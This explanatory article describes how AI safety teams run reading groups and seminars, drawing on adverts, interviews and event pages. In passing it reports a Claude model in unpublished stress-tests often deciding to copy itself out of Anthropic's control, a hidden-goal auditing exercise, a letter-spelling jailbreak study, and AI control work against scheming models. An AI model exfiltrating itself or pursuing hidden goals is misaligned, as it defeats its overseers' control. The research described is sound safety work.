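# Internal seminars and reading groups in AI safety teams

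## What are internal seminars and reading groups, and how do outsiders learn about them?

Internal seminars and reading groups are recurring meetings in which a research team discusses papers, shares unfinished work or hears a speaker. Hospitals and universities have held them since the nineteenth century. AI safety teams hold them too, but outsiders know far less about these meetings because many of the teams are part of companies or a government and seldom describe their schedules publicly.

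A safety team is a group, inside an AI company or independent, whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes one such team at Google DeepMind, which monitors the written reasoning of AI models for signs of misbehaviour, studies what happens inside the models, and tests whether a model would commit sabotage if it had the chance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) puts the whole field at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others. Its technical count includes 50 people at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 10 at Redwood Research, a small laboratory in Berkeley. These figures are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, and a commenter said that the Google DeepMind team had more than 40 people. Counts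 also vary with who is included. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, said that about 200 people work on safety there, according to the running news feed *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, but he included staff who build guardrails and those who write the specification of how models should behave. Team size affects what meetings are needed, because two hundred people can't keep up with one another over lunch as fifteen can.

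### The meetings and their neighbours

In a reading group, members discuss a text they have read beforehand or read together. Doctors call this a journal club. William Osler founded the first formal one in Montreal in 1875, largely to share the cost of periodicals he could not afford alone. An example from a safety team appears in the AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025), an advert for someone to manage its alignment researchers (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend). The institute promised recruits a learning culture "including paper-reading groups and Friday afternoons dedicated to deep learning", but gave no further detail.

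A seminar series is a regular meeting at which one speaker, from inside or outside the team, gives a talk and takes questions. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs the weekly *FAR Seminar* at a Berkeley office shared by several organisations. At the seminar on 7 October 2025, Marius Hobbhahn gave a talk titled "Can you just train models not to scheme?"

At a work-in-progress meeting, members show colleagues unfinished results for criticism. In its *Research Manager* advert, GovAI, a London organisation that studies how to govern AI, said it wanted its next research manager to organise "work-in-progress sessions, seminars, and retreats". GovAI had about 15 full-time researchers at the time and planned to have more than 25 within a year or two.

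Organisers use these names loosely, so a group's name is a poor guide to what happens at its meetings. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, advertised a bi-weekly event called "Reading and Learning" that was really a seminar, in which a speaker presented for forty minutes of the hour, often on the speaker's own paper. The University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group* was really a reading group, which planned to meet weekly and discuss papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and academia after a short introduction. Some groups are both, and the fullest published record of this kind is MIT CSAIL's *Reading Group*, which comes from a laboratory that is not a safety team. Its members vote on a theme and read around it for a few weeks. Of the fourteen sessions listed between February and June 2026, nine were discussions among members and five had an invited speaker, each time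 an author of the paper discussed.

Several other kinds of meeting look like internal seminars from outside. In a project meeting, people working on the same project decide who does what next. Most people at a work-in-progress meeting are invited because they have no part in the project. GovAI's advert lists its sessions and seminars under different headings from tracking researchers' progress, one-to-one meetings and quality control of publications.

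An internal seminar can end in disagreement without anyone having failed, whereas a formal safety review ends in a finding that somebody has to act on. Anthropic has committed to an internal review in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, as the leader of the team concerned explained in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. OpenAI has put its safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

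An onboarding course has a syllabus and an end date, while a reading group chooses its texts as it goes along. A public talk is for outsiders, and speakers normally leave out whatever their employers want to keep private. The FAR Seminar has features of both an internal seminar and a public talk. Its regular audience works in the building, but FAR.AI publishes the titles and speakers.

### What the meetings are for

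Organisers seldom explain why they hold such meetings, and the explanations they do give are usually half a sentence long. GovAI wants its sessions to "foster collaboration and knowledge sharing". The Cambridge organisers hoped theirs would lead to joint research. Matching purposes to formats therefore mostly means reasoning from how each format works.

Keeping up with the literature is the purpose people name most readily for a reading group, but a group can only partly achieve it. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, built its third review around some 800 links and still called the result shallow. The MIT group got through fourteen texts in about four months, which is too slow to cover a field. A reading group can, however, get several people to read one paper properly, with someone there to notice flaws such as a missing control condition. For breadth,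 a team does better with talks, including very short ones, because the audience doesn't have to prepare. The shared office in Berkeley also hosts lightning talks and lunchtime sessions, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*.

Criticism helps most when it comes early, before a researcher has spent months and a large computing budget on a flawed experiment. Work-in-progress meetings can provide it at that stage. A seminar on a finished paper comes too late to save the experiment, but an outside speaker may not share the team's assumptions, and can also hear objections that the speaker's own colleagues missed. Reading groups criticise research too, but the researchers who did the work are usually absent. Their absence makes the discussion franker, but it also means that they don't benefit from the criticism.

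Another purpose is to build shared context, meaning the aims, past results and current arguments that team members can assume their colleagues know. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind wants all its work to feed into one overall approach made of many separate bets. That is hard to do unless people know what colleagues on the other bets have found. A talk by a team member suits this purpose best, because everyone hears the same explanation at the same time. A reading group spreads context more slowly, though perhaps more deeply, since people reveal what they believe when they argue about somebody else's paper.

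Reading groups are somewhat better than seminars for training newcomers. A new member hears how experienced colleagues judge a result and, under a rotation (in which members take turns choosing the text, presenting or chairing), soon has to judge one in front of them. This might matter more in AI safety than elsewhere because a team can include people from many fields. The manager of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, for example, would be in charge of complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists as well as machine-learning scientists. Some of them presumably arrive knowing little about how engineers train large models, and the Friday afternoon sessions on deep learning seem meant to help them, though the institute does not say so.

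Meetings may also help a team choose its research directions, though this link is the hardest to establish. Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, explained in the company's early 2025 hiring post that he generally does not assign people to topics. Researchers can take up a project if they convince him that it has a decent chance of reducing risk and if they find enough collaborators to keep it moving. He guessed, using what he called a "completely made up number", that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, through formal authority, persuasion and deference. A work-in-progress meeting is an obvious place to pitch a project, since potential collaborators and probably Shah are in the audience. But researchers could also do this in informal conversations, and Shah does not say where the persuading happens.

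### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have to learn about these meetings indirectly, from job adverts, public comments by staff, publications that grew out of internal discussion, and event pages. They do not normally get minutes or attendance lists.

Job adverts are usually the most current of these sources, but employers write them to attract applicants. Their strength as evidence depends on what the employer commits to. GovAI lists organising work-in-progress sessions as a duty, and a new manager would find out within weeks if nobody wanted them. That is fairly good evidence that GovAI values such sessions, but weaker evidence that they were already running well, since employers also hire people to start things. The AI Security Institute mentions its reading groups as an attraction of the job, but doesn't say how often they meet or who comes. Stock phrases are weaker evidence still. Anthropic's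 advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* mentions "frequent research discussions", but the same sentence appears in its adverts for *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, a role in a group building an AI scientist, and *Startup Partnerships*, a job courting startups in France and southern Europe.

Recruiters know that readers discount these claims. Shah introduced his praise of the team's culture in 2025 with the words "while everyone says this", and he and Farquhar used them again in July 2026. Such praise is indeed common. Adverts also go out of date. The AI Security Institute stopped taking applications for its post on 15 June 2025, and nobody can tell from the advert whether the Friday afternoons continued after that.

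A staff member's account can be far more specific, because someone who was in the room can say who spoke and what went wrong. But it is one person's view at one date. When Shah gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast, he stressed at the start that "these opinions are mine alone". His subject was AI risk, but the same caution applies to anything a team leader says about the team's habits, and a junior colleague might well describe the same meeting differently. Accounts can also go out of date. Wiblin, the host, gives the recording date as 4 December 2025. By the following July, Shah and Farquhar were writing that things had "changed a lot" since their summary of August 2024, and that risk-assessment work once done largely within their team now involved a huge number of teams across Google. Redwood Research's leaders answered questions from the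 public in October 2021, when it had ten people on staff, so anything they said then about working together describes a very small group.

By-products are published texts that grew out of internal discussion and so give indirect evidence of it. A good example is Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a monthly collection of small results from the company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models. The team asks readers to treat the results as they would those of a colleague who shares preliminary experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Readers can infer with some confidence that members show each other unfinished work. One note from September 2025 names two authors and a separate editor, so at least one colleague went over it before publication. But the lab meeting is only a comparison, and the team does not say that anyone presented the note aloud. Nor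 can a reader tell from the note who objected or how long they talked. The best evidence that the meetings work would be the results that the group persuaded members not to publish, but those leave no text for outsiders to read.

Event pages are the most precise source because they give names, titles and dates, but they are also the narrowest because organisers list only the meetings that outsiders may attend or hear about. Even these lists may be incomplete. FAR.AI calls its seminar weekly, yet three consecutive entries on its page are dated 16 September, 7 October and 28 October 2025, three weeks apart. Either the series met less often that autumn or FAR.AI did not list every session. A busy public programme also doesn't show whether an organisation holds internal meetings, such as sessions to criticise its own drafts.

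For many teams, outsiders will find no sign of such meetings in any of these places. This is weak evidence that the teams hold none, because hardly anyone has a reason to announce a reading group. From 1903 to 1911, for example, a club of Harvard lecturers met every month to discuss its members' work. It kept no records of its ordinary meetings, though it did preserve a yearly bound volume of the members' papers.

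Safety teams have stronger reasons than the lecturers did to keep their discussions private. Their members may be discussing models that the company has not released, or weaknesses that it has not fixed. Shah and Farquhar say that their team has not yet published its recent experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge, and that most of its work on mitigations is also unpublished. A team that holds back its results is unlikely to publish its reading list. Arb Research searched a year of papers and forum posts for its review, but left out privately shared documents and chat servers, where a reading group would leave traces. It warned that relying on public information meant its review was off "by some additional unknown factor".

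Farquhar and Shah discuss their team's culture, outside mentoring and interviews at some length in their hiring post, but don't mention a reading group or seminar. At most, this suggests that they didn't think such a meeting would win over applicants. A team of this size probably holds some, since research groups of every sort regularly discuss papers and drafts, but that is a guess based on other researchers' habits rather than on anything this team has published.

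## What is known about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Anthropic has published the most about its meetings of the three companies, but it has clearly described the frequency, leader and format of only one, a company-wide address by the chief executive. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have explained how they decide what to work on, and in 2022 they published eight team members' views on arguments the team had discussed internally. OpenAI's researchers have presented safety work in public, but this reveals little about how they discuss it among themselves.

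Little is on record, partly because people seldom write such conversations down. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts about the risks of AI because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces".

### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that he speaks to the company for an hour every two weeks, working from a three- or four-page document. The meeting is called a DVQ, short for Dario Vision Quest. He covers subjects such as product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, then takes questions and answers more of them in writing on the company's chat system. He says a large fraction of the staff attend, in person or by video.

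This meeting resembles a seminar in that the speaker prepares a text and takes questions from employees. But the speaker is always the head of the company, and he talks about where it is going rather than whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Safety researchers can learn what the leadership believes and challenge it in front of colleagues, but they wouldn't bring a puzzling graph there to discuss.

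The main evidence about meetings among researchers comes from job adverts. For more than two years, Anthropic has stated in its research adverts that it hosts "frequent research discussions" to make sure that it is pursuing the highest-impact work at any given time. The same line appeared in an advert for an interpretability manager in April 2024 and in the Alignment Science advert in January 2026, where it remained in July.

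The line at least gives a purpose, which few organisers do. Just before it, Anthropic explains that its researchers work as one team on a few large efforts instead of many small puzzles. A company that works this way loses a lot if one of those efforts is bad, so it has good reason to keep asking whether they are the right ones. The recruiters tell applicants that Anthropic therefore greatly values communication skills.

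Little more can be inferred from the wording. The next paragraph of the advert illustrates the company's research directions only with work that staff did before Anthropic existed, such as the language model GPT-3. Somebody probably wrote the whole passage, including the line about discussions, in the company's early days, and later recruiters copied it into adverts for very different jobs. If so, it describes Anthropic's meetings when the company was small. "Frequent" could mean daily or monthly, and "research discussions" could cover anything from a seminar to a conversation at someone's desk.

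The strongest evidence of a reading group is Anthropic's April 2024 job advert, *Team Manager, Interpretability*. It lists research reviews, reading groups and code reviews as examples of team processes that the manager would find ways to improve. Employers don't usually ask a manager to improve something that doesn't exist, so the interpretability team very probably had at least one reading group at the time.

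Anthropic split the leadership of each of the three subteams between a technical lead, who had the main say over the direction of research, and a manager, who looked after people and projects. The advert suggests that the manager was responsible for the reading groups, though the technical lead may well have picked the papers. Members' backgrounds ranged from physics and neuroscience to policy and product, so they had much to explain to one another. The "research reviews" might have been meetings to discuss work in progress, or checks on each paper before it went out.

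By January 2026 the examples had gone. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a notice for people who might want such a post in future, gives the corresponding duty only as identifying improvements to processes that help the team operate effectively. Somebody probably just shortened the sentence, so the change is weak evidence that the reading groups ended. Code reviews disappeared from it too, and a team that writes so much software has surely not stopped checking its code.

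#### What staff and visitors have described

Emmanuel Ameisen, who led one of the main 2025 papers from Anthropic's interpretability team, described a team meeting in an interview that year, Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*. Someone at the meeting asked how many people were on the team at least partly because they had read one of its illustrated papers and found it compelling. Everyone, including Ameisen, raised a hand. So the team meets as a group, and on that occasion it discussed a question that wasn't tied to a particular project. But Ameisen told the story to explain why the team puts so much effort into its diagrams, without saying who chaired the meeting or how often the team holds one.

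The same interview suggests that some important discussion happens outside meetings. The hosts asked whether the team had debated whether to publish its methods, since future models might learn from the papers how researchers inspect them. Ameisen said the team had so far leaned towards publishing, but that the trade-off was a "dinnertime conversation topic". The team's best-known public demonstration also began informally. Someone found a pattern inside the model Claude that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and made an internal demo in which the pattern was always on, so Claude brought every conversation round to the bridge. Colleagues found it hilarious, and the company released it. As far as Ameisen remembered, nobody had drawn up a list of candidates.

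Ameisen also recalled an exercise in which one team trained a model to have a hidden goal and then challenged other teams to find out what was wrong with it. Ameisen described this as some of the most fun to be had at Anthropic. The resulting paper appears in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* under March 2025. Such an exercise tests researchers' methods much as a critical audience tests a speaker's argument, with the advantage that the organisers know the right answer. It was a special event rather than a regular meeting.

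In April 2025 a visiting philosopher spoke to Anthropic's alignment researchers about whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, and later posted a transcript. The host had said the audience would know the field well, so the speaker assumed a good deal of background and spent most of the time on unfinished arguments. Listeners could interrupt whenever something made no sense. The speaker recorded the talk but offered to cut any question the asker wanted kept private.

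The speaker also asked Anthropic's staff, who were already trying to automate parts of their own work, what had got in their way and whether the slides had missed any obstacles. This is a good use of an outside seminar, since the visitor could hear from people with practical experience and the staff could hear an argument from someone outside their daily work. The speaker said the talk was part of a series, but this was a series of essays, not of seminars at Anthropic. We can't tell from one talk how often the company invites outside speakers.

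#### Notes from the interpretability team

The *Circuits Updates* come closest to showing what members of the interpretability team tell one another. In the April 2025 issue, Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes as they would a colleague speaking for a few minutes at a lab meeting, and it repeated the request word for word in June 2026. Anthropic called the updates monthly in August 2025, but Ameisen said they come out "almost every month when we get to them".

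A note in the April 2025 issue gives an idea of their scale. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a failed jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. This one spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter, and they had planned to use it only as a baseline for comparison with a successful one. According to Anthropic's published account, they traced the model's computation and were surprised to find that it was refusing for a different reason than when someone made the request openly. Further tests showed that the odd spelling made the model refuse even a harmless question about how to detect a bomb. Chen and Lindsey could not establish why.

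Ameisen seems to have had this note in mind when describing an update about a jailbreak that took colleagues a few days. A recent, surprising result that is only partly explained is the kind of work people bring to a work-in-progress meeting.

Another note in the same issue shows how much internal readers can miss. Chen and Joshua Batson studied features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers try to match to concepts. Some features are active on a large fraction of the text the model processes, and researchers had often dismissed these as noise. Chen and Batson examined the ten most active and found a plausible meaning for six.

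On 2 May, Chen and Batson added a paragraph thanking Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, for telling them about two recent papers on closely related features. Both papers reported that such features tend to come in opposed pairs. Chen and Batson looked for this pattern in their own features and did not find it. Neither they nor their editor had mentioned the papers in the original note, so a researcher at a rival company pointed out related work, as members of a reading group might hope to do for one another.

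Some of the notes are more developed than the comparison with a lab meeting suggests. In June 2026, Kevin Der and two co-authors described a way of finding the features that matter over a whole turn of a conversation, rather than one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they already had a full paper to refer readers to. They reported mixed results. An AI judge preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new ones and 95% with the old ones.

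Anthropic says that its interpretability team's informal updates inspired the Alignment Science Blog, which is meant for alignment researchers' notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication. The blog lists nineteen items from January to July 2026. It also lists many full papers, so a post there is weaker evidence that anyone presented rough results to colleagues than a *Circuits Updates* note is. The blog's origin is better evidence that the two teams pay attention to how each other works.

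#### The internal review duty

In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, described a required internal review that is easy to confuse with a critical seminar. Whenever Anthropic runs new evaluations of a model, staff write a report on what the model can do and, if those capabilities call for protective measures, another on the safeguards. Under the company's policy at the time, Anthropic then had to ask for comments from internal teams that could see the work. The comments helped the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to release the model or train a larger one.

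Hubinger's team was responsible for this review. Hubinger described the people who run the evaluations and build the protections as the first line of defense, and the stress-testing team, which looks for flaws in their work, as a "second line of defense".

A seminar audience also looks for flaws, but colleagues can skip the seminar or sit through it in silence, and the speaker is free to change nothing. Hubinger's team, by contrast, has to examine every report, and its criticisms go to two people who must then make a decision. Each review is prompted by a new evaluation, while seminars follow a regular schedule. The review is clearly the better safeguard for a model about to be released to the public, but it can't help someone with a half-formed idea for an experiment, because there is no report to review yet.

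The same people may well take part in both, since Hubinger's team also does research. The team deliberately builds models that misbehave, to study how dangerous they are and whether safety methods work on them. Hubinger gave the audience a preview of unpublished work in which Claude often decided to copy itself out of the company's control, but would not tell them what situation had led to this, which colleagues at an internal talk would presumably have heard.

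Anthropic's adverts, interviews and notes don't show who chose the texts for the interpretability team's reading groups, whether those groups still meet, or whether the alignment researchers have their own reading group. They also don't describe any work-in-progress meeting.

### OpenAI

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The following February, Burns and Izmailov presented the team's first major paper in a talk at the OpenAI Forum, which hosts public events (*Weak to Strong Generalization*, 2024). Unlike an internal seminar, the talk had an audience that included outside software developers, and a member of OpenAI's developer relations staff introduced the speakers. Collin Burns explained from the beginning how companies use human feedback to train models, which his teammates would not have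 needed to hear. The philosopher who visited Anthropic could leave out most of this background.

In the paper, the team tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model, as people may one day have to do with superhuman AI. They trained GPT-4 on answers from the far weaker GPT-2, including its mistakes, and measured how much of the gap between the two models' scores GPT-4 closed. In an example from the talk, GPT-2 scored about 62% and GPT-4 scored about 90% when trained on correct answers, a gap of 28 points. If GPT-4 scored 84% after training on GPT-2's answers, it would have closed 22 of those points, or nearly four-fifths of the gap.

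On some language tasks the team did about that well, using a method that let the stronger model favor its own answers when they disagreed with its teacher's. But neither of the two improvements Pavel Izmailov described helped predict which of two chatbot answers is better, a task that matters a great deal for training models safely. Izmailov said the team was still looking for a satisfying solution.

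A team might spend many work-in-progress meetings on an unsolved problem like that. The Superalignment team may have discussed it every week, but outsiders can't tell from a public talk about a finished paper. They also can't tell who objected to the method during the work, or whether the team rehearsed the talk in front of colleagues.

By the time of the talk, Izmailov had moved to another team, and OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team that May, so even a detailed account of its meetings would describe a group that no longer exists. The format, frequency and leadership of any internal safety seminar or reading group at OpenAI are unknown. The lack of any mention in the talk does not suggest that the company has none, since a speaker would be unlikely to bring one up with an audience of software developers.

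### Google DeepMind

In a hiring post from early 2025, Rohin Shah wrote that researchers on his team at Google DeepMind choose their own projects but have to convince him of the value. He made a partial exception for Frontier Safety, the part of the team that works on Google's rules for severe risks from AI, where people are somewhat more likely to receive particular tasks. His published account of the team doesn't describe its meetings.

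Shah also said that he prefers straightforward, useful work that mainly requires good execution over attempts at a breakthrough, because he expects a steady run of modest successes to achieve more in less time. He also looks for projects that benefit from being done at Google DeepMind. Either the company should eventually want to adopt the results in its own practice, or the research should need something that only a large laboratory has, such as enormous computing power or access to the inner workings of the best models. He used to think that the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but he changed his mind. If someone now wants to do important work that has neither advantage, he is more likely to suggest doing it with outside collaborators or as a mentor to outside researchers.

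This helps team members propose projects, because they know in advance what questions they will have to answer. It also shows that written documents can serve some of the purposes of a meeting. The team had a draft roadmap for research on the safety of advanced AI, which it used for internal planning before publishing any version. However, Shah described priorities as an unspoken combination of many people's views, which he found hard to pin down.

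Shah wrote that any team member can raise an objection and that people will listen. He is a team leader and was praising the team's culture to possible recruits, so someone who objected to a project and was overruled would be a better source on this point. Shah did not say whether people object in meetings, in comments on a document or in private.

#### The 2022 survey

The posts that DeepMind's alignment team published in 2022 are better evidence of internal discussion, because they show some of what people disagreed about. At the time, one member counted about 20 to 25 full-time people on the company's two alignment teams. Shah and Geoffrey Irving, recruiting for both teams in May 2022, explained that the alignment team used mainly abstract argument to judge whether a safety technique would work on more powerful systems. The other team, Scalable Alignment, relied more on experiments. Arguing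 in the abstract was much faster but gave the alignment team less useful feedback from reality. Researchers who work this way need colleagues to find the flaws in their arguments, because they won't find them by experiment.

That summer, members of DeepMind's alignment team discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had published the list in June. The team wanted to clarify which arguments worried them most and what these implied for their work, according to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team, ran a survey and published the results on 12 August, stressing that they did not represent the views of DeepMind as a whole.

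Eight people gave opinions and comments anonymously. For each section of Yudkowsky's list, Krakovna made a table with one row per argument and arranged the eight answers in each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can see how the group split on an argument but can't follow one person's answers across rows. This protects people who disagree with their managers, but it also makes the team's discussions harder to judge. If each row contains one firm "disagree", the team may have had one determined sceptic or eight people who each doubted something different.

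The eight who answered were only part of the alignment team, and they may have cared more about the subject than colleagues who didn't answer. Their answers are also less independent if they wrote them after the discussions, because people often agree more after talking, sometimes because they heard a good argument and sometimes because they deferred to a senior colleague.

Krakovna said in a later interview that people on the team disagreed most with the idea of a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop everyone in the world from launching a dangerous AI system. She understood Yudkowsky's institute to believe that only a group with its own advanced AI could take such a step. Team members doubted that a pivotal act was necessary and were more hopeful that companies, at least Western ones, could cooperate to slow down or agree on safety standards. They also objected on moral grounds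 to a plan in which a small group acts alone on everyone's behalf.

Krakovna did accept other arguments on the list. She largely agreed, for example, that it would be hard to stop an AI system from thinking of harmful solutions without also making it worse at solving problems in general. The survey was useful partly because it separated such points from the ones in dispute. The disagreement depended partly on whether countries could cooperate without help from powerful new AI technology, and whether developers would know how capable their own models were. A team can research the second question, but it can mostly only wait to see whether governments cooperate.

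#### The posts on threat models

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Krakovna recalled that when her team discussed this warning, people seemed to be interpreting it in different ways. They needed to agree on what Soares meant before they could usefully debate whether he was right, so she helped write a more exact version of the warning.

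The sharp left turn argument had three claims: capabilities would improve suddenly instead of gradually, existing alignment techniques would then fail, and people would be unable to intervene effectively, for instance by noticing the change coming and stopping the training. The DeepMind team also examined what could cause such a jump in a real system, because Soares had relied largely on an analogy with human evolution. Krakovna thought that if a sharp left turn was likely enough, the team should devote more of its research to preventing or surviving one.

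This is the clearest known case at any of the three companies of an internal discussion leading to a published text. It also shows how discussion can reveal differences in interpretation that a survey alone would miss, because eight people can all tick "agree" beside an argument that each understands differently.

In November, Krakovna collected the year's posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, published under her forum name, Vika (2022). In one, from June, Ramana Kumar, writing alone, asked whether an AI system's capabilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. Two others, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, published on 1 November, and *Threat Model Literature Review*, dealt with threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Krakovna names the same eight authors for both, including Shah and herself. The survey also had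 eight participants, but they were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the same people.

Writing a literature review together is a little like running a reading group, because several people have to read the same work and agree on a description of it. The eight authors may have met to do this, or divided up the reading and commented on a shared draft. Either way, a jointly signed post is less informative about discussion than the survey, where eight people could keep disagreeing in public. Co-authors normally settle their differences or cut the disputed passage before they publish.

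It is also unclear whether any of this took place in a regular meeting. Krakovna wrote of "some discussions" within the team, which could have been sessions of a standing reading group or a few conversations arranged in response to the interest in Yudkowsky's list.

In a later review of the survey, Krakovna wrote that the team was working on basically everything the post had listed as possible implications for its research. The discussions may have led the team to those topics, or its members may have listed what they already wanted to do. She guessed that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's, but she had not repeated the survey and said she didn't really know. By the summer of 2024, the company's safety teams had grown by more than a third for the second year running, so many of the people whose opinions she was guessing at had joined after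 the original discussions.

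## What is known about Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other safety groups?

Redwood Research has been much more open than any of the three companies about how its staff learn, argue and make mistakes, but outsiders don't know whether it has ever run a regular reading group. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised its reading groups, but only in half a sentence. FAR.AI publishes the speakers, titles and dates of its seminar, but this is also the seminar least like a private team meeting.

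### Redwood Research

Most of what is public about daily work at Redwood comes from *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation of nearly four hours between two senior Redwood researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. They recorded it around the middle of 2025 and looked back over four years. Both had made many of the decisions they were judging, and people in that position usually flatter their employer. Their account is more believable because they mostly criticized Redwood, though colleagues who left might tell it differently.

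Some discussion at Redwood happens in writing. At least one researcher, Greenblatt, keeps running lab notes that colleagues read and answer. He once remarked in them that his thoughts felt far more compressed than his prose, and some colleagues replied that they couldn't think at all without putting things into words. Notes like these can partly replace a work-in-progress meeting, because colleagues may see a half-formed idea on the day someone has it. Greenblatt told the story as office lore, and didn't say how many people keep such notes or whether anyone has to read them.

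Redwood's main line of research grew out of the last twenty minutes of a meeting in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Redwood's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested discussing what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt kept working on the question for two weeks and then for a couple of months. The result was AI control, a set of methods meant to prevent disaster even if an AI system is working against the people who run it. Shlegeris had been giving talks on much the same question for years, updating his answer as the technology changed. He couldn't explain why this conversation went further than the earlier ones, though one difference is that Greenblatt had time to follow it up.

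He remembers losing faith in interpretability, the previous line of research, while alone. In December 2022, during a week's break in a course Redwood was running on the subject, he paced the classroom where he had been lecturing and asked himself whether the work made sense. Greenblatt recalled that both of them had grown pessimistic before the course began. Neither of these turning points seems to have come from a scheduled seminar, though two remembered episodes are weak evidence of how many smaller corrections people made in ordinary meetings.

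Redwood's internal criticism failed at least once. Shlegeris said that the first version of its first paper made the results sound better than they were. Readers complained after publication, most helpfully Holden Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board, and Redwood then published an apology with a more careful account. Any colleague who had seen the results could have raised the same objection beforehand, and perhaps someone did but lost the argument. Shlegeris blamed a wish to look strong and competent while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits. If that is right, a better-run meeting might not have helped much, since the authors had a reason to resist the criticism.

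People also disagree about whether the team had read enough before it started that project. In 2023, anonymous critics argued that a more thorough literature review and more talks with specialists would have saved a lot of time and money. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, answered that the team had reviewed the literature beforehand, including the papers the critics cited, and had discussed the proposal with relevant experts. He accepted that the project contained important mistakes, but he did not accept that ignorance of the field was one of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, added that after any ambitious project fails, someone can explain convincingly why failure was inevitable. He said people had advised him against pursuing several of his most successful ideas. A reading group on earlier failures might have improved the plan, or it might only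 have discouraged the team from trying it.

The same critics said that Redwood never wrote up much of its research. They argued that a written report is useful even if it stays internal, because it helps new people join a project and draws more detailed comments than an informal presentation. They estimated that writing one takes perhaps 10–20% of a project's time. Shlegeris and Greenblatt confirm that most of Greenblatt's interpretability work was never published. They don't say whether he presented it to colleagues, but Shlegeris could still describe its main lesson years later, so at least one colleague evidently knew about it.

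#### Training newcomers

Redwood's best-documented training effort was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which brought about forty participants to Berkeley in December 2021 for three weeks of intensive machine learning. Shlegeris modelled it on a programming school he had attended at 19. He explained that a learner who gets stuck on a tiresome detail can lose hours, but someone sitting nearby can often solve it at once, so the learner can work for most of the day without losing momentum.

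He wanted some participants to join Redwood, but he was also happy for them to go elsewhere. He estimated that about 70% of the motivation was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them well. Many participants, perhaps most, did end up in the field, though he pointed out that plenty would have got there anyway. Greenblatt, who had agreed to write teaching material and help in class, also came to Redwood through the course.

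Participants' comments support the claim that the teaching was good. One participant, from the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), called the programme the best learning experience of her life by a fairly wide margin. By 2023, her group had taken on three employees and two people on trial through Redwood's various programmes. The interpretability course of the following winter has a weaker reputation. The anonymous critics said that Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior people and that many of their projects had too little guidance from experienced researchers. Both programmes were temporary, so neither shows how new employees normally learned.

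Shlegeris said that reading the blog archives of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Redwood's board, was a big part of how he and Greenblatt got started in 2021. Greenblatt thought the posts had contributed something, but that talking to people, including Christiano, had probably mattered more. They had read the same texts at about the same time, yet disagreed about how much the reading had helped them. Asking members whether a reading group works is likely to produce similar disagreement.

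Shlegeris and Greenblatt think most people in the field lack the vocabulary for a productive argument. For example, they said, people often fail to distinguish between using a safety technique to stop an AI system from developing bad aims and using it to limit the damage if the system already has them. They said only a couple of dozen people have the whole set of distinctions ready to use, though they were judging others by their own way of dividing up the subject. Greenblatt wished the field had a textbook, or at least common knowledge of what the disagreements are. He didn't think there was very much to learn, and Shlegeris had seen some newcomers pick it up immediately.

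That calls for shared context across a whole field. Inside Redwood, Shlegeris seems to think that working alongside colleagues provides it. He was considering hiring more people to write about the future of AI, partly because he thought being surrounded by Redwood's culture would improve their writing. When Redwood's leaders took questions from the public in October 2021, one of them said that the only outsiders whose thinking about alignment research seemed exciting were those who had spent a very long time considering the risks and discussing them with others who were interested.

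#### Hiring speed and culture

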